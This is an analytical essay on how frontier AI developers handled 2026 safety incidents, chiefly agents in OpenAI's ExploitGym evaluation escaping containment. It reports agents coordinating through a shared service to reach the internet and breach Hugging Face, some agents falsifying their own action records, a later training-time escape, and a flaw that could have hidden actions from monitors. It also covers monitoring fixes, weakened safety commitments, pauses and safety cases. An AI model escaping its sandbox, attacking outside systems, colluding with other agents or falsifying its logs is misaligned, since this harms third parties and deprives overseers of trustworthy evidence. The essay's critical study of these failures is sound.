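| By 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet and leave messages for one another | An internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity on the research network | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | A shared software service fails, and staff find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI takes it offline, makes repairs and resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July |
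| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigate but see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare what they have found | OpenAI stops ExploitGym and tells the public the next day |

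*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had obtained and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them while responding to the attack against it.

Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew it had caused the attack, as the third prediction would suggest. But OpenAI had much of the information it needed and misjudged what it meant. Its staff and tools had picked up signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or failed to act on.

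The decision on 27 June is easier to understand if hacking tests often set off security alerts. Suppose 1 run in 200 involves a real escape, and an escape makes an alert ten times as likely. After an alert, the chance of an escape is still only about 5%, so staff who let the run continue will be right about 95% of the time. But besides the alert, these staff had already established that agents were exchanging messages through the shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network. Stopping would have delayed one evaluation, and even a 5% chance of an escape seems enough to justify that delay.

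The repairs in early July are harder to defend. Staff had found that agents controlled a service inside the research environment, and two days later OpenAI thought its fixes were good enough to resume cyber evaluations. The next day, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. This sounds more like poor communication than a wish to avoid bad news, though the two can be hard to separate, as they were at NASA.

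### What the investigations concluded about containment

OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access was not enough, because the agents could still reach shared services that offered an indirect route. It had not expected the agents to cooperate, and they found previously unknown flaws in the software. Agents used the shared service both to contact one another and to reach the internet, so it was the kind of common weakness that makes several safeguards fail together. OpenAI now says that safeguards must be independent and that nobody should assume any single one is fully robust.

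METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, shows how completely the isolation had failed. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to attack it mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scoring worked. OpenAI had been relying on the shared service to keep users' activity apart, but the investigators understood that the service had not been explicitly designed to do this.

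Some agents had also falsified the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A developer relies partly on such transcripts to judge whether its safeguards worked, so the falsifications weaken the evidence for any later finding that they did.

OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. It chose the dates, could remove non-public information, and excluded the earlier training incidents, its own response and its planned fixes. METR says that, apart from what the published text notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, and that OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to see more data. METR stands by its findings, but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

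METR did not check OpenAI's report either. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Someone looking for bias would most want to know why staff thought the containment was adequate on 27 June and 7 July, and the public therefore has only OpenAI's account of that. METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

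### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model that had driven most of the attack. It removed the shared service from the research environment involved, reduced internet access and put high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and evaluation of frontier models.

In June, the run continued because staff did not think they had to stop it. Under a new procedure, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Staff still decide what counts as a false alarm, but they have less room to postpone an expensive pause by asking for more evidence.

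OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the records of the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI developed the system with this attack in mind, so the replay was a fairly easy test. Even an early alert helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the run after the alert in June.

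A less predictable test of the system came in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI found this failure itself, which counts against the third prediction. But it discovered the weakness in its containment only through a live incident, about two months after it had started to strengthen that containment.

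OpenAI then paused training and set teams of its own agents to look for ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that they found flaws that let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the internet. In this case, OpenAI's own assessment did find problems before they caused another incident. (Outsiders had found others first. In their review that summer, METR and Redwood Research discovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).)

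OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI chose that standard itself, and the standard does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

A developer could make this kind of judgment less subjective by estimating how many flaws its testers have missed. Suppose two teams search independently and find ten and eight flaws, with four in common. If all the flaws are equally easy to find, there are about 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 in total. The teams found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Even so, a developer could decide before the search how many remaining flaws would be too many.

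### Requirements that gave way

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes cases collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to and violations of AI companies' safety policies. The group looks for failures, so its cases cannot show how often developers keep their commitments, but several fit the second prediction.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity. Under the company's framework, that rating appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet the requirement. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside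 commentators, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

This makes the High rating weaker evidence of caution, because it led OpenAI to do less than its rules seemed to demand. OpenAI also treated uncertainty in two different ways. It applied the rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold, but it did not apply the requirement even though it could not measure the model's autonomy. OpenAI may have described the rule's original purpose correctly, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

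xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the limit did not apply to models designed for coding. A later model scored 49%. One score just under the limit could easily be chance, but xAI made the exemption for coding models when it had a coding model that exceeded the limit.

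Google's case is more ambiguous. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026, an updated version of Gemini's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that it had also run additional ones. If it ran them before the release, it may have kept its promise but explained itself badly.

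In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It had already written a separate document to comply with California's safety law. Gallagher says this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic's more detailed promises remain voluntary. Anthropic's original policy created pressure to deny dangerous capabilities, but Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it, does not believe this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

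eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August. The timing fits the second prediction, because Astra was then close to the level at which the existing rules could halt its development. But the attack on Hugging Face was also a good reason to revise the rules, which had failed to prevent it. The case for bias will be much stronger if the new version weakens the requirement to halt than if it keeps the requirement and adds clearer tests for containment.

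### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers also made decisions in 2026 that slowed them down. Several of these decisions involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

| Decision | What came before it | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses some higher-risk training environments (summer) | Its models had breached three companies | The pause lasted several weeks |
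| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release (summer) | The attack on Hugging Face | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI delays its largest planned training run (August) | The same attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Ended on 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A model reached the internet during training | Ended on 1 October |
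| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal alignment tests | OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back |
| Anthropic delays its next main training run (November) | A decision to do more work on security and alignment | Still in force, with training due in January |

The first four decisions followed incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presents the August slowdown as a response to a model's escape, and OpenAI named both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons. Anthropic described its pause of training environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), after the discovery of its own breaches.

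An incident changes a developer's incentives because outsiders start watching more closely. They are more likely to notice another failure, and a second failure soon after the first would probably bring a heavier penalty. Even a company that cares only about its own interests may then do better to pause briefly. OpenAI's two pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days, a real loss in such a close race. They are evidence that OpenAI will stop after a visible failure, but not that it would stop in response to a warning like the one in June.

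The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against bias. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could have disputed this result to keep its release date but shelved the model instead, which contradicts the first prediction. Publicity is a poor explanation, because the news came out through a press report. However, the decision came soon after the September escape, when releasing a model with that fault would have been unusually risky for OpenAI, so earlier incidents may have influenced it.

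Anthropic made its most expensive decision of this kind in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview, months before it discovered that its models had breached other companies. The two strongest counterexamples to the first prediction therefore come from different developers. Each had a model ready or nearly ready and decided that its own tests did not justify a public release.

OpenAI now has more formal points at which to stop, which helps. In September, it wrote that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. It also promised to slow or stop whenever going ahead would pose an "unacceptable" safety risk. The evaluation gives staff a definite moment to object, while the promise depends on what OpenAI considers acceptable.

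Anthropic also raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5, released in July, to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. A developer that always chose the most reassuring answer would have kept the earlier rating. But the higher rating did not prevent the release, so it hurt Anthropic much less than a pause would have, and incidents over the summer would have made "very low" harder to defend.

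Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the risk estimate rose when the rating changed. If "very low" meant a risk below 1% and "low" meant 1% to 5%, the estimate could have risen from 0.9% to 1.1%, or from 0.1% to 4%. The first change would hardly matter, while the second would be a fortyfold increase. If each rating had a stated probability range, outsiders could see the difference and, after enough models, check whether the estimates had been too low.

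### Whether a safety case would reduce discretion

A developer that pauses has to decide what it must show before it resumes. It could set this out in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI hopes to build. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them for decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it.

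A safety case for ExploitGym might have claimed that the test would not harm anyone outside OpenAI. Three narrower claims would support this one, each needing evidence: agents cannot reach the internet, staff will notice quickly if they do, and staff can stop them before they cause damage. The first was already doubtful by 26 May, when agents in training got online, and the alert on 27 June gave OpenAI another reason to doubt it. With a written case, the staff on duty would have had to explain why its claims still held, which is harder than deciding that one run need not stop.

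On 28 September, during its second training pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This demands less than a full safety case. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to a company's internal use of a model or to its release.

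Some of the guidelines would reduce developers' discretion. OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that block further work. If a developer sets such a threshold before it sees the results and cannot easily change it, it has made part of the decision in advance. OpenAI also recommends systems that can pause a run automatically after a serious alert, and records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. Other parts of a safety case would still depend on judgment, such as whether two layers of isolation could fail for the same reason.

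By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but it still judges for itself whether they are sufficient, and its internal safety group is allowed, but not required, to review them. The timing of the second pause also gave outsiders little opportunity to object. OpenAI resumed training three days after publishing its guidelines and described the tests behind that decision in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, more than three weeks later.

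In that form, a safety case mostly documents the developer's discretion. It is still useful because critics can test a specific written claim, and the developer will find it harder to change its reasons afterwards. But Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX was also a structured argument, and nobody seriously challenged its assumption about how quickly pilots would react. A safety case would limit OpenAI's discretion much more if someone the company could not dismiss had the power to reject it and keep the training run stopped.
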